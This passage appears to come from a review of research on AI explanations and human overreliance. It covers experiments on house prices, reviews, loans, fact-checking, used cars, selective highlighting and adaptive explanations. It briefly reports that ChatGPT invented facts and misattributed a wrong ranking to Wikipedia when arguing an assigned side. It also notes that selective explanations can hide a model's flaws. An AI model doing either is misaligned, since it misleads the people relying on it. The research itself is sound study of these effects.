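Suppose the hypothesis is that a house sold for a high price rather than a medium or low one, and the evidence is that it is in a popular area. If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are in popular areas, the weight is log (0.6 / 0.2) = log 3, or about 1.10 using natural logarithms.

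The weight tells us how much the evidence should change our minds. If the three price ranges are equally common, the odds of a high price start at 1 to 2. The location multiplies them by three, which gives odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 60% of high-priced houses in popular areas.)

Logarithms let us add the weights of several facts. Suppose the house is also very old, as are 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others. Its age has a weight of log (0.1 / 0.4), or about −1.39. The total is now −0.29, so the two facts together count slightly against a high price, and the probability of a high price falls to 27%.

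Adding weights in this way assumes that each fact provides separate information. If well-built houses also tend to have good kitchens, counting both facts in full exaggerates the evidence. People may also know that a fact is irrelevant despite its large weight. For example, Le and colleagues note that a clinician should ignore dense hair in a photograph of a patient's skin. They suggest multiplying each weight by a number for the fact's importance, which would be zero for the hair.

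### Evidence for every price range

Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their AI was a model trained on house sales in Ames, Iowa. In the main experiment, 302 online participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age, location and construction quality. The researchers chose six houses that the AI got right and six that it got wrong.

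One group saw the AI's recommendation and the weight of evidence for it. A second group, in the explanation-only design, saw the same evidence but no recommendation. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no recommendation.

| Measure | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation only | Evidence for all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
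| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

In the conditions shown in the last two columns, people never saw the AI's recommendation, so they could not follow or reject it. The reliance figures for these conditions measure how often people's answers matched the AI's hidden prediction when it was wrong and how often they differed from it when it was right.

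Overreliance was about 20 percentage points lower in both groups without a recommendation, whether people saw evidence for one price range or for all three, so the reduction seems to come from hiding the recommendation. People who saw evidence for all three ranges were also much more likely than those who saw it for only one to reach the AI's answer when it was right.

This comparison put the explanation-only design at a disadvantage, because people in that group saw whether a fact counted for or against a price range, but not which range it was. Many gave up on the evidence and used their own knowledge of houses. In the nutrition experiments, by contrast, a sentence about the fat in avocados made sense by itself.

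#### What the Brier score leaves open

Le and colleagues measured the quality of decisions with the Brier score rather than by simply counting correct answers. Participants divided 100 points of likelihood among the three price ranges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the likelihood they gave their answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an answer 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while someone who gives a wrong answer 40% scores only 0.16.

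The group with evidence for all three ranges had significantly better scores than either of the others. They may have got more answers right or been less confident when they were wrong, but we cannot tell which from the Brier score alone. The reliance figures do not show which either, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one. All three groups' average scores were worse than 0.25, which a person would score by this formula if they gave every answer a likelihood of 50%.

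Hiding the recommendation was also unusually valuable in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people otherwise behaved the same way, those who saw the recommendation would get between 74% and 77% of answers right, compared with between 68% and 73% for those who saw evidence for all three ranges. These are rough estimates, since people might trust a better AI more, but the advantage of hiding the recommendation could disappear with a more accurate AI.

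#### How people used the evidence

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain each of their decisions in writing. People who saw evidence for all three price ranges mentioned that evidence more often than the other groups did. The other groups relied more on the facts about the house. Some people who saw evidence for all three ranges noticed that two had similar support and realised that the AI's evidence was not enough to choose between them. Participants who received a recommendation could not easily see this.

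Misleading evidence was a bigger problem. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. If the evidence for every option comes from the same mistaken model, showing more of it will not help people find the mistake.

### Explaining the second most likely answer

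A less drastic approach keeps the recommendation and also explains the AI's second most likely answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with real AI models on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

Bansal and colleagues wanted people and AI to be able to correct each other's mistakes, so they used an AI that was about as accurate as unaided people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, and others saw explanations of the top two answers. For the reviews, these explanations highlighted words that favoured each answer. For the LSAT questions, they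 were short written arguments.

Explaining both answers could help people notice evidence against the AI's recommendation. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted might stop there. In a pilot with beer reviews, explaining only the recommended answer made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and explaining both answers weakened this effect. The main study had around 100 people per condition and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two designs on any of the three tasks. Neither design was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence with no explanation.

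Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second answer only when the AI was less confident. As intended, this made people less likely to agree with the AI on those cases, but it did not make them more accurate overall. One reason may be that the researchers chose sets of reviews in which the AI was right about 18 of the 25 lower-confidence reviews and wrong about seven. An explanation that makes people equally doubtful about all 25 could lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones, so they also need help to work out which seven are wrong.

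#### How much the explanations could have helped

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, later re-analysed the results for the reviews to find out how much improvement had been possible. Software produces an explanation from the review and the AI's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from the explanation. People can still gain from it if it helps them use something in the review that they would otherwise have missed.

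Guo and colleagues therefore estimated how much the explanations could add to what people's own decisions already reflected, and found that nearly every type could add almost nothing. Explaining both answers made no difference to accuracy on book reviews (95% confidence interval −1 to 1.4 percentage points) and lowered it by two percentage points on beer reviews (−3 to −1).

They also re-analysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people find very difficult. Explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Even highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so the content of the explanations cannot account for all of the improvement. But the comparison suggests that beer and book reviews were poor tests of whether explanations help. People can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and with only two possible answers, they have little need for an AI to point out the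 alternative.

### Predicting the result of each choice

An AI can also tell people what it expects each option to lead to. This seems useful to a lender, who presumably cares more about losing money than about which of an applicant's details influenced the AI most. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study with 121 people and a real AI trained on records from an online lending company.

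Participants decided whether to grant each of 12 loans, with advice from an AI that was right about eight of them. One group saw only its recommendations, another also saw the predicted financial results of granting and refusing each loan, and a third saw how important each feature of the application was to the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a lender had made the opposite choice, so the researchers used estimates to define the correct decision.

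People followed wrong recommendations 70.9% of the time when they saw the predicted results and 62.0% of the time when they saw only the recommendation. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14), and accuracy was almost the same, at 65.5% and 65.9%. The feature-importance group followed wrong recommendations 62.5% of the time.

Most of the apparent increase came from predictions that a loan would lose money. People followed 80.6% of recommendations with a negative prediction, compared with about 70% in the other groups, although this difference was also not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this because, according to prospect theory, losses affect people more strongly than equal gains.

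The format covers both decisions, but it may still persuade people to choose one of them. The same model produces the recommendation and the predicted results, so when it misjudges a borrower, the predicted results support the wrong recommendation. A forecast in dollars could also look more certain than it is. Showing a range of possible results for each decision might make that uncertainty clearer, but Jakubik and colleagues did not test this.

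### Arguments for and against a claim

A language model can produce arguments for almost any answer, so it can easily provide a case for each side. In fact-checking, showing people both cases helped them when the model's own answer was wrong and harmed them when it was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible.

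Some participants saw an answer and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Others saw its best case for the claim beside its best case against it, with no overall verdict. Si and colleagues call this a "contrastive explanation", but it is not contrastive as defined here because it does not explain why one answer is better than the other.

| | ChatGPT's own answer was right | ChatGPT's own answer was wrong |
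|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% correct | 49% correct |
| One answer with an explanation | 87% correct | 35% correct |
| A case for and a case against | 73% correct | 56% correct |

ChatGPT's own answer was right for 78% of the claims. Per 100 claims, showing both sides instead of a single answer would prevent about five mistakes but cause about 11 new ones. If people behaved the same way, the two-sided format would be better only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. Each condition had only 16 people, so the break-even point could be quite different in a larger study.

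The benefits arose partly because some arguments were weak. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To argue against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. Sometimes ChatGPT did not argue its assigned side at all, and people sensibly took this as a clue about whether the claim was true.

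Other false arguments were harder to spot. One claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins, when he was actually fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the wrong ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, while its argument against gave the right one. A reader who doesn't know baseball has little reason to prefer either. The most common reason participants gave for their decisions was that one side was more convincing (42%). How convincing an argument seems is a poor guide to the truth if the model writes equally well on both sides. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be better at making a false claim sound plausible.

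People who read passages from Wikipedia were about as accurate as those who read a single ChatGPT explanation, and the two-sided format was no better than the passages. The passages took longer to read than a single explanation (2.5 minutes per claim versus 1.0), but they gave people evidence they could check without relying on ChatGPT's reasoning.

### Splitting one recommendation into parts

An AI may combine several kinds of information that point to different decisions. Showing people how it assessed each kind might help them notice a conflict and examine the recommendation more carefully. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found no sign of this in an experiment with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable.

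A real AI, GPT-5.1, made a recommendation based on both photographs and specifications. Half of the participants saw only this recommendation. The other half also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When those two conclusions disagreed, these participants saw support for both possible decisions.

The researchers chose cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the recommendation was right, but it still influenced people. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow correct recommendations more often (80.0% compared with 70.8%) and reject wrong ones less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to either rate.

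It may have been reasonable for people to trust agreement, since two experts who reach the same conclusion independently are often more reliable than one. Here, though, the same model made every assessment and could repeat the same mistake. Disagreement between the parts might be a real warning in other systems, but these participants received no outcome feedback, so they could not have learned whether it was one here.

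Half of the people in each group also saw written explanations, but there was no evidence that these helped them use conflicts between the two assessments. The explanation of the overall recommendation drew on both the photographs and the specifications, while the explanation of each separate assessment drew only on its own source. Mishra and colleagues suggest that designers explain why the two assessments conflict instead of making a separate case for each. Explanations improved accuracy slightly, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The most accurate group, which saw both the separate assessments and the explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, while following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

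A dissenting opinion from outside the system can have more effect, though not always a useful one. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right. In both experiments, disagreement did not help people judge which answer was correct.

### When more options are likely to help

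The strongest reason to present several options is that people cannot choose the right answer if they never think of it. This reason applies best to decisions with many possible answers, such as a diagnosis. But the tasks about reviews, loans, claims and cars had only two possible answers, the task about houses had three price ranges, and the LSAT questions had four options. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about the kind of decision for which Miller proposed evaluative AI.

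More options also mean more to read. Six facts about each of three price ranges make 18 pieces of evidence, and six about each of the seven exercises would make 42. Participants in the house-price experiment took no longer with evidence for all three ranges, so a small number of options may be manageable. With many options, designers would have to leave some out, and omitting the right diagnosis could mislead a doctor even if the system recommended nothing.

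Giving each option equal space can create a false balance. If an AI has strong evidence for one answer and one weak reason for another, writing a paragraph on each makes the choice look closer than it is. People may then reject good advice, as they appear to have done in the fact-checking experiment. Reporting the weight of evidence reduces this problem by showing how strong each reason is, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

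As with deciding first, the risk of losing good advice is greater when the AI is usually right. People can gain more when they have knowledge that the AI lacks, because they can use it to judge the competing evidence.

### Whether people would learn more

None of the experiments on houses, reviews, LSAT questions, loans, claims or cars tested people afterwards without the AI's help. Their results concern immediate benefit and reliance, so they do not show whether seeing several options improves task learning.

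The results for the explanation-only design in the nutrition experiments and for predicted foils in the exercise experiment give some reason to expect that presenting evidence for several decisions could help people learn. Someone who compares the evidence for several house prices might likewise learn which features distinguish an expensive house from an ordinary one. She would probably learn less from a label such as "strong evidence in favour" than from a sentence explaining why the feature matters.

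Arguments on both sides could also teach people false information. When a language model argues for and against every claim, one side always supports the wrong conclusion, and the model may invent facts to support it. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations can leave people worse at a task when they later work alone. Outcome feedback might prevent some of this harm by showing people which side was right, but they would still need to know which statements were false.

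Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study found out after every answer whether they were right, so they could have learned when to trust the AI. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that unaided people would not have made, and participants in that task were the most likely to say they had ignored its help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, which would be learning about the AI rather than task learning.

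The house-price task would be a good task for testing learning. Researchers could add a pre-test, a post-test and a fourth group that saw the AI's recommendation with evidence for all three price ranges. Comparing this group with the group that saw the same evidence without a recommendation would show whether people learn more when they have to reach the answer themselves. A comparison with the group that saw a recommendation and evidence for that answer alone would show whether people learn anything from seeing the extra options.

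## Showing only part of the reasoning

A designer can shorten the explanation of a single decision, but this requires a rule for what to keep. In a 2023 experiment, people followed fewer wrong recommendations when the screen played down reasons they would probably find irrelevant, but the benefit appeared with one selection of cases and not with another. Nobody appears to have isolated how shortening an explanation affects how well people learn the task.

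### What each rule leaves out

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose three rules based on how people choose what to mention in an explanation: relevance, abnormality and changeability. Other researchers use a fourth rule, which is to deliberately leave a gap for the reader to fill. The table applies all four rules to an imaginary model that refuses a loan because of the applicant's low income, recent requests for credit and postcode.

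| Rule | Possible reader | What the explanation keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A loan officer checking the decision | Low income, recent requests for credit | The postcode, which the officer considers irrelevant |
| Abnormality | An engineer looking for faults in the model | The postcode | The other two reasons, which the engineer expected |
| Changeability | The applicant | Recent requests for credit | Income and postcode, which are hard to change |
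| Deliberate gap | A trainee loan officer | "Look at her income and her recent requests for credit." | Why these make the loan risky |

The relevance rule can produce opposite explanations for different readers. The loan officer doesn't need the postcode, but someone auditing the model for discrimination would want to see it first, because a postcode can be a proxy for race.

The abnormality rule follows the preference for unusual causes that Miller described. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation*, argue that the effect of norms on people's judgements about causes follows naturally from treating explanation as communication. If they are right, the best part of the reasoning to show depends on what the listener already takes for granted, so a designer cannot identify it by looking at the model alone.

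Showing only the factors a person can change suits people who want a different result next time. Some software searches for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but Lai and colleagues note that it doesn't account for whether the person could make that change. For example, an applicant can stop asking for credit much more easily than she can double her income. People also differ in what they can change, and changing one factor may alter others that the model uses.

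Many explanations are selective before anyone applies these rules, because the software lists only the features that most affected the model's output. Contrastive explanations are also selective, because they omit whatever the two options share.

### Predicting which words a reader would find relevant

Lai and colleagues tested the relevance rule on film reviews. In a concurrent design, people received a real AI's recommendation and judged whether each review was positive or negative. The researchers trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of a separate set correctly.

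A program called LIME produced the original explanations. It estimates how much each word in a review contributed to the AI's answer by fitting a simpler model that behaves like the AI for that review. The screen highlighted the ten most important words, in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if they pointed to a negative one. Darker shades marked stronger effects.

Some of these words make sense to a human reader, such as "masterpiece" or "waste". Others, such as "this" and "to", do not. To tell them apart, the researchers first collected opinions on ten sample reviews, chosen because their important words also appeared in many other reviews. They tried two ways of asking:

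- Open-ended input: people wrote down the words that mattered to their own judgement of the review.
- Critique-based input: people saw the AI's highlighted words and said whether they agreed that each was important.

#### From a few opinions to new reviews

Nobody could rate every word in advance, so a second model, the "belief prediction model", estimated which words in a new review the reader would find relevant. It represented each word as a list of 100 numbers from an existing collection, in which words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. If a reader had picked "excellent", the model might therefore predict that they would also find "superb" relevant.

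The model used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

probability that the reader finds the word relevant = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The *x* values are the word's 100 numbers. The model learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from the reader's opinions. A word with *s* = 2 has a probability of about 0.88, and one with *s* = −2 about 0.12.

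The model also needed examples of irrelevant words. People giving open-ended input never named any, and those giving critiques did so unreliably, because they tended to reject words whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's overall sentiment. A reader might reject "annoying" in a positive review, for instance, even though the word is clearly relevant to judging reviews. The researchers therefore randomly picked words the person had not chosen and treated them as irrelevant.

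When the model classed a highlighted word as irrelevant, the screen showed it in grey instead of red or blue. Readers could still see that the AI had used the word.

This method treats a word as equally relevant wherever it appears, even though "like" expresses an opinion of a film in "I like it" but not in "like a child". With both kinds of input, the words it greyed out most often included "no" and "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. With critiques, they also included "bad".

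### Readers who chose for themselves

The first experiment had 118 online participants, about 40 in each of three groups. One group saw the original explanations. Each of the other two groups gave one kind of input on the sample reviews and then saw explanations based on their own opinions. Everybody judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

The selective explanations did not significantly change accuracy (*p* = 0.09) or overreliance (*p* = 0.06). If anything, people who had given open-ended input did worst on both. People in the two selective groups rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, although the difference in understanding was borderline for the open-ended group (*p* = 0.05). Both groups also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because they had to give their opinions on ten extra reviews.

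Those ten reviews make the ratings hard to interpret. Unlike the group with original explanations, the selective groups had practised the task and had some control over what the AI showed them. Any of their ratings could reflect the practice or the control instead of the greyed-out words.

The open-ended group had also provided very little data for the prediction model. On average, they named 11.1 different words, compared with 51.9 for people who gave critiques. With an equal number of words assumed to be irrelevant, that made about 22 examples for fitting the model's 101 parameters. The open-ended group's ten most common choices were all words of praise or pleasure, such as "amazing" and "enjoyable", while the critiques also produced "annoying", "waste" and "worst".

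As a result, the model often greyed out "best" and left trivial words in colour for the open-ended group. For example, the AI had wrongly classified a warm review of a performance by the singer Deanna Durbin as negative. One participant in this group still saw "this" and "to" marked as negative words, while those words were grey for a participant who had given critiques.

Mistakes in all three groups were heavily concentrated in two of the 20 reviews. Selective explanations reduced errors on those two but increased them on others. Lai and colleagues concluded that their choice of reviews had distorted the results, and varied the reviews in the next experiment.

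### Readers who relied on other people's choices

The 161 participants in the second experiment gave no input. Instead, the researchers combined the critiques from the first experiment by majority vote and trained one prediction model for everyone. Half of the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and the other half judged reviews selected at random. In each half, some people saw the original explanations and others saw selective ones.

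| Outcome with random reviews | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The differences in accuracy and overreliance were both significant. The AI was again wrong about half of the reviews, so these figures imply that people followed correct recommendations about 94% of the time with the original explanations and 95% with the selective ones. The selective explanations helped people reject wrong advice without making them less likely to accept correct advice. Few of the other designs tested so far have had this effect. Having people decide first or showing them both sides of a claim usually reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

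The gain would be smaller in normal use because the AI would be wrong less often. If it were right 85% of the time and people otherwise behaved the same way, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a film, so some of the improvement may only have undone harm from the AI's wrong answers.

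With the original 20 reviews, selective explanations did not significantly affect accuracy or overreliance, and the trend was slightly unfavourable. Choosing reviews at random gives a better idea of what happens with film reviews in general, because the result does not depend on one set of 20. But only about 40 people saw each version, and the same design did not help in the other half of the experiment. A replication with other reviews would be more informative than further analysis of these.

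People again felt they understood the AI better with selective explanations than with the original ones, for both sets of reviews. They did not find the AI more useful, and the task was no more demanding, so Lai and colleagues attribute the higher usefulness ratings in the first experiment to people's control over the explanations. People took about the same time with either version (*p* = 0.76), so the slight gain in speed in the first experiment probably came from practice.

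In the 2023 work, overreliance fell significantly among people who had contributed nothing to the explanations, but not among those who had contributed. Ahn and Alikhani nevertheless describe the work as suggesting that overreliance falls when users contribute.

### How highlighting may expose a mistake

Lai and colleagues think selective explanations helped by changing the balance of highlighted colours. When the AI is wrong, most highlighted words support the wrong answer. Suppose it calls a positive review negative and highlights six words in red (negative) and four in blue (positive). If two of the red words are "this" and "to", greying them out leaves four red and four blue. The share of highlighted words that support the correct answer rises from 40% to 50%, which gives the reader more reason to doubt the AI.

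In the random reviews that the AI got wrong, this share rose from 35.9% to 43.5% on average, compared with a rise from 77.7% to 79.2% in those it got right. Words that a reader would consider irrelevant seem to have contributed more to the AI's mistakes than to its correct answers, so removing their colour made the mistakes in particular look less well supported.

This account is sensible, but the change in highlighting was not enough by itself. The share also rose for wrong predictions in the first experiment and in the fixed reviews of the second, yet people's decisions did not improve in either case. Even in the random reviews, most of the coloured words supported the AI's wrong answer on average, so readers must also have used what the review said.

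The grey words may also have helped by showing readers when the AI had reasoned poorly, for example by relying on "this" and "to". Lai and colleagues suggest that people can find a model's errors by comparing how it decides with how they think it should decide, and that the grey words may make this comparison visible. Deleting the irrelevant words altogether would separate the two explanations. If people still did better, the balance of colours would be enough to explain the benefit; otherwise, the grey words themselves must have been useful.

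Both accounts require someone to know which features matter. The participants who supplied opinions could judge film reviews well, but a panel of laypeople could easily grey out the decisive detail in a medical scan. Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts in such cases.

### How selection can hide a flaw in the model

This kind of explanation removes or plays down the reasons that look wrong to the reader. If a hiring model rejects an applicant partly because of her postcode, and the relevance rule deletes the postcode, the recruiter sees what looks like a sensible decision based on experience and qualifications. The recruiter doesn't learn about the flaw and may trust the model more.

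Leaving out part of the reasoning matters most when people are learning about the AI. A reader who repeatedly sees a film-review model rely on words such as "this" could work out when to distrust it. If the interface hides those words, the model will appear to reason much as she does, and its mistakes will be harder to predict.

In both 2023 experiments, people felt they understood the AI better when the explanation played down the strangest part of its reasoning. But they only rated a single statement about their own understanding, and neither experiment tested whether they could predict the AI's answers. A tidier explanation may well make a model easier to follow, but it can also make people think they understand the model when it works differently from the explanation.

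Lai and colleagues acknowledge a tension between selectivity and faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. They offer several replies.

Greying out a word instead of deleting it keeps the information on the screen. A designer can preserve even more by keeping the original highlights and underlining or otherwise marking the relevant words. These options address the concern about concealment only if people still look at the less prominent words. A loan officer in a hurry may ignore grey words, and the experiments did not record what people read.

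The rules for choosing what an explanation shows can also differ by reader. An engineer looking for faults should see abnormal features first, and an auditor should see features that could lead to unfair decisions. This works well for organisations that have engineers and auditors. It helps the person making the decision less, because they are often the only one looking at a particular case and may be the first to encounter a new kind of mistake.

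Lai and colleagues also point out that some researchers accept imperfectly faithful explanations if these help people work with a model. LIME's word scores were already only estimates. However, an approximation that consistently removes what the reader would object to always makes the model look better than it is, unlike one with random errors.

They also say that selection should help people process information, not deceive them, and that people should keep control over what they see. A button that restores the full explanation would be an obvious way to give them that control, but it would not be enough on its own, judging by how rarely people asked for extra information in the face-matching experiments.

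Someone also has to decide whose opinions count. People with little time or knowledge may give poor input and get worse explanations as a result. A panel avoids that problem but may not represent every user, and a company could choose a panel that makes its model look good. Lai and colleagues leave open how to regulate this.

### Short and full explanations of the same decision

People do not always prefer the shorter explanation. In 2025, Ahn and Alikhani asked laypeople to rate explanations of decisions in written scenarios on topics such as loans, medical diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations. In one scenario, a bank's AI refuses a home renovation loan to a 67-year-old retiree, who asks a chatbot why. Participants did not use a working AI or make any decisions themselves.

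The six types of explanation differed in what they compared the decision with and how many of its causes they covered. The wordings below are illustrative.

| Type | Causes covered | What Jane might read |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All | "We refused the loan because of your credit score, income, debts and payment history." |
| Counterfactual | Only the minimum | "We would have approved it if your credit score had been 50 points higher." |
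| Contrast with other people | Only the minimum | "Applicants we approved had higher credit scores." |
| Contrast with her own past | Only the minimum | "We approved your last loan because your credit score was higher then." |
| Similar case, short | Only the minimum | "We also refused another applicant with a low credit score." |
| Similar case, full | All | "We also refused an applicant with a similar credit score, income, debts and payment history." |

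Ahn and Alikhani found that the value people saw in contrastive and selective explanations depended on the situation and the person. They reject the assumption that either property helps everyone.

They compare the choice of length to a trade-off in statistics. If a short explanation names the cause the reader had in mind, she gets a precise answer, but if it names another, she may find it irrelevant. A full explanation is more likely to include the right cause, but she may miss it among the others. For example, Jane wonders whether the bank refused her because of her age or her retirement. A short answer about her credit score would not tell her, whereas a complete one would at least show whether age was on the list.

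We cannot learn much about the effect of selectivity alone from this design, because every contrastive explanation was also short. The two types based on similar cases are the fairest comparison, since both refer to another person with the same outcome but one covers far more causes. However, the other person also has to resemble Jane more closely in the full version, so even these two types differ in more than length. The ratings also do not measure reliance or task learning.

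### Leaving a gap for the reader

A partial explanation makes the reader do more work by withholding a step they need, whereas most selective explanations aim to save the reader effort. For example, a trainee given the first two steps of a calculation has to work out the third before she can tell whether the AI's answer follows. Partial explanations are a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 could reduce overreliance.

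De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 paper, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, people were less likely to rely on incorrect answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and even less likely when they saw complete solutions.

In this case the gap did not improve on the full explanation, and the effort of checking may have been the reason. *AI Watchdog* also cites five 2023 experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze alone. A person can trace a fully drawn route and notice where it crosses a wall. If the AI draws only half the route, she has to find the rest herself before she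 can be sure, and she may accept the AI's answer without checking it.

Task difficulty seems to affect that decision. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that people in the 2025 study engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. Leaving out part of the reasoning may therefore work least well on hard cases, where people most need help. How much is left out ought to matter too, since a beginner can supply a missing last step much more easily than a missing method.

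People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more in that study, as they had from cognitive forcing in 2021. In an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that a patient would be violent, as psychiatrists do, three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. According to *AI Watchdog*, the designs failed particularly with people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

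Ordinary explanations can produce the reverse pattern. When a real AI model was wrong and not very confident, Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of its individual predictions reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition and increased it among those high in it. Perhaps people who dislike effort benefit from having the reasoning laid out, while people who enjoy it find ways to justify a weak answer, though this is speculation. The results suggest that partial and full explanations may help different people.

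Repeated use could weaken the effect. De Jong warns that people may learn to respond to prompts for reflection without thinking, as they do with warnings that appear too often. A worker who fills in the same kind of missing step every day could start doing it by routine. People who think critically only when the software marks a gap may also miss unmarked gaps.

### Selectivity and task learning

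The 2023 experiments on film reviews did not test people unaided before and after, and the results on partial explanations concern reliance. This is typical of the field. The measures Raees and Papangelis list from 22 experiments include accuracy, several kinds of reliance and many ratings, but no test of what people can do alone. One of the 22, the 2025 exercise experiment, did include such a test, but it changed the foil and the amount of reasoning at the same time.

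The nutrition experiments showed that people can learn something from single sentences, but did not compare them with longer versions. The step-by-step hints in the 2026 study of chat assistants in a sense left out part of the reasoning, but they also changed how people interacted with the assistant.

To isolate the effect of selectivity, researchers could give everyone the same recommendations and the same number of practice cases, and vary only the reasons shown. One group would see all the reasons, another would see two chosen by an expert, and a third would see two chosen at random. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the choice of reasons matters or only the length of the explanation. The final test should include cases in which an omitted reason decides the answer, because a short explanation could teach people the main reason but leave them worse at spotting exceptions.

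Using readers' own opinions to choose what they see can hide what they need to learn. Suppose someone comparing two meals believes that butter is fatty and avocado is not. When asked which foods are relevant to fat content, she picks only the butter. The system then greys out the avocado, even though its fat content is the one thing she needed to learn about. This hardly matters for film reviews, since most readers already know which words express an opinion, but for a learner it could confirm the mistake that the explanation should correct.

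Lai and colleagues see abnormality as the better rule for gaining new knowledge, because it favours reasons the reader did not expect. They add that these reasons should be verifiably correct. A film-review model's reliance on the word "this" is surprising, but it would teach a reader nothing true about films. An expert could check the surprising reasons before learners see them, but that would take more work than asking learners what they already believe.

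## Choosing the explanation for each person and decision

The designs so far mostly give everyone the same kind of help with every decision. But people differ in what they already know, and an AI is more reliable on some cases than on others, so some researchers have built systems that decide each time whether to explain, in what form, and whether to include a recommendation. These systems have often improved people's decisions while the AI's help was available. A system designed to improve task learning was much less successful.

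### Learning which explanations help a quiz player

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) built a system that chose explanations for each player and question in Quizbowl, a trivia game. Players see a question one word at a time and compete to answer first. The clues start out obscure and get easier, and players lose points for wrong answers, so they have to judge when they know enough to risk answering.

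A real AI showed its best guess throughout and updated it after every four words. The recommendation was therefore always visible, and the system chose which of these to add:

- the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from the AI's training data
- highlights on the words in the question that most affected the guess
- highlights on the same words in the similar questions
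- a colour signal, called Autopilot, that suggested answering now or waiting.

Some of these only make sense together, which leaves 20 possible combinations, including none. Feng and Boyd-Graber call the result "selective explanations", but their system switched whole explanations on and off instead of choosing which reasons to show within an explanation.

They treated the choice as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler finds out what a machine pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the system has some information before it chooses. For each question, it worked as follows:

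1. It took in the wording of the question, the AI's confidence in its leading guesses, the player's record so far and the extent of the highlighting.
2. It predicted the player's score with each of the 20 combinations.
3. It chose one combination and kept it for the whole question.
4. It used the player's actual score to improve its predictions. It never found out how she would have done with the other 19.

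The score, called "expected wins", estimates from past games how likely an answer is to beat an opponent. A correct answer halfway through the question earns 0.3 points, and one at the end earns 0.05.

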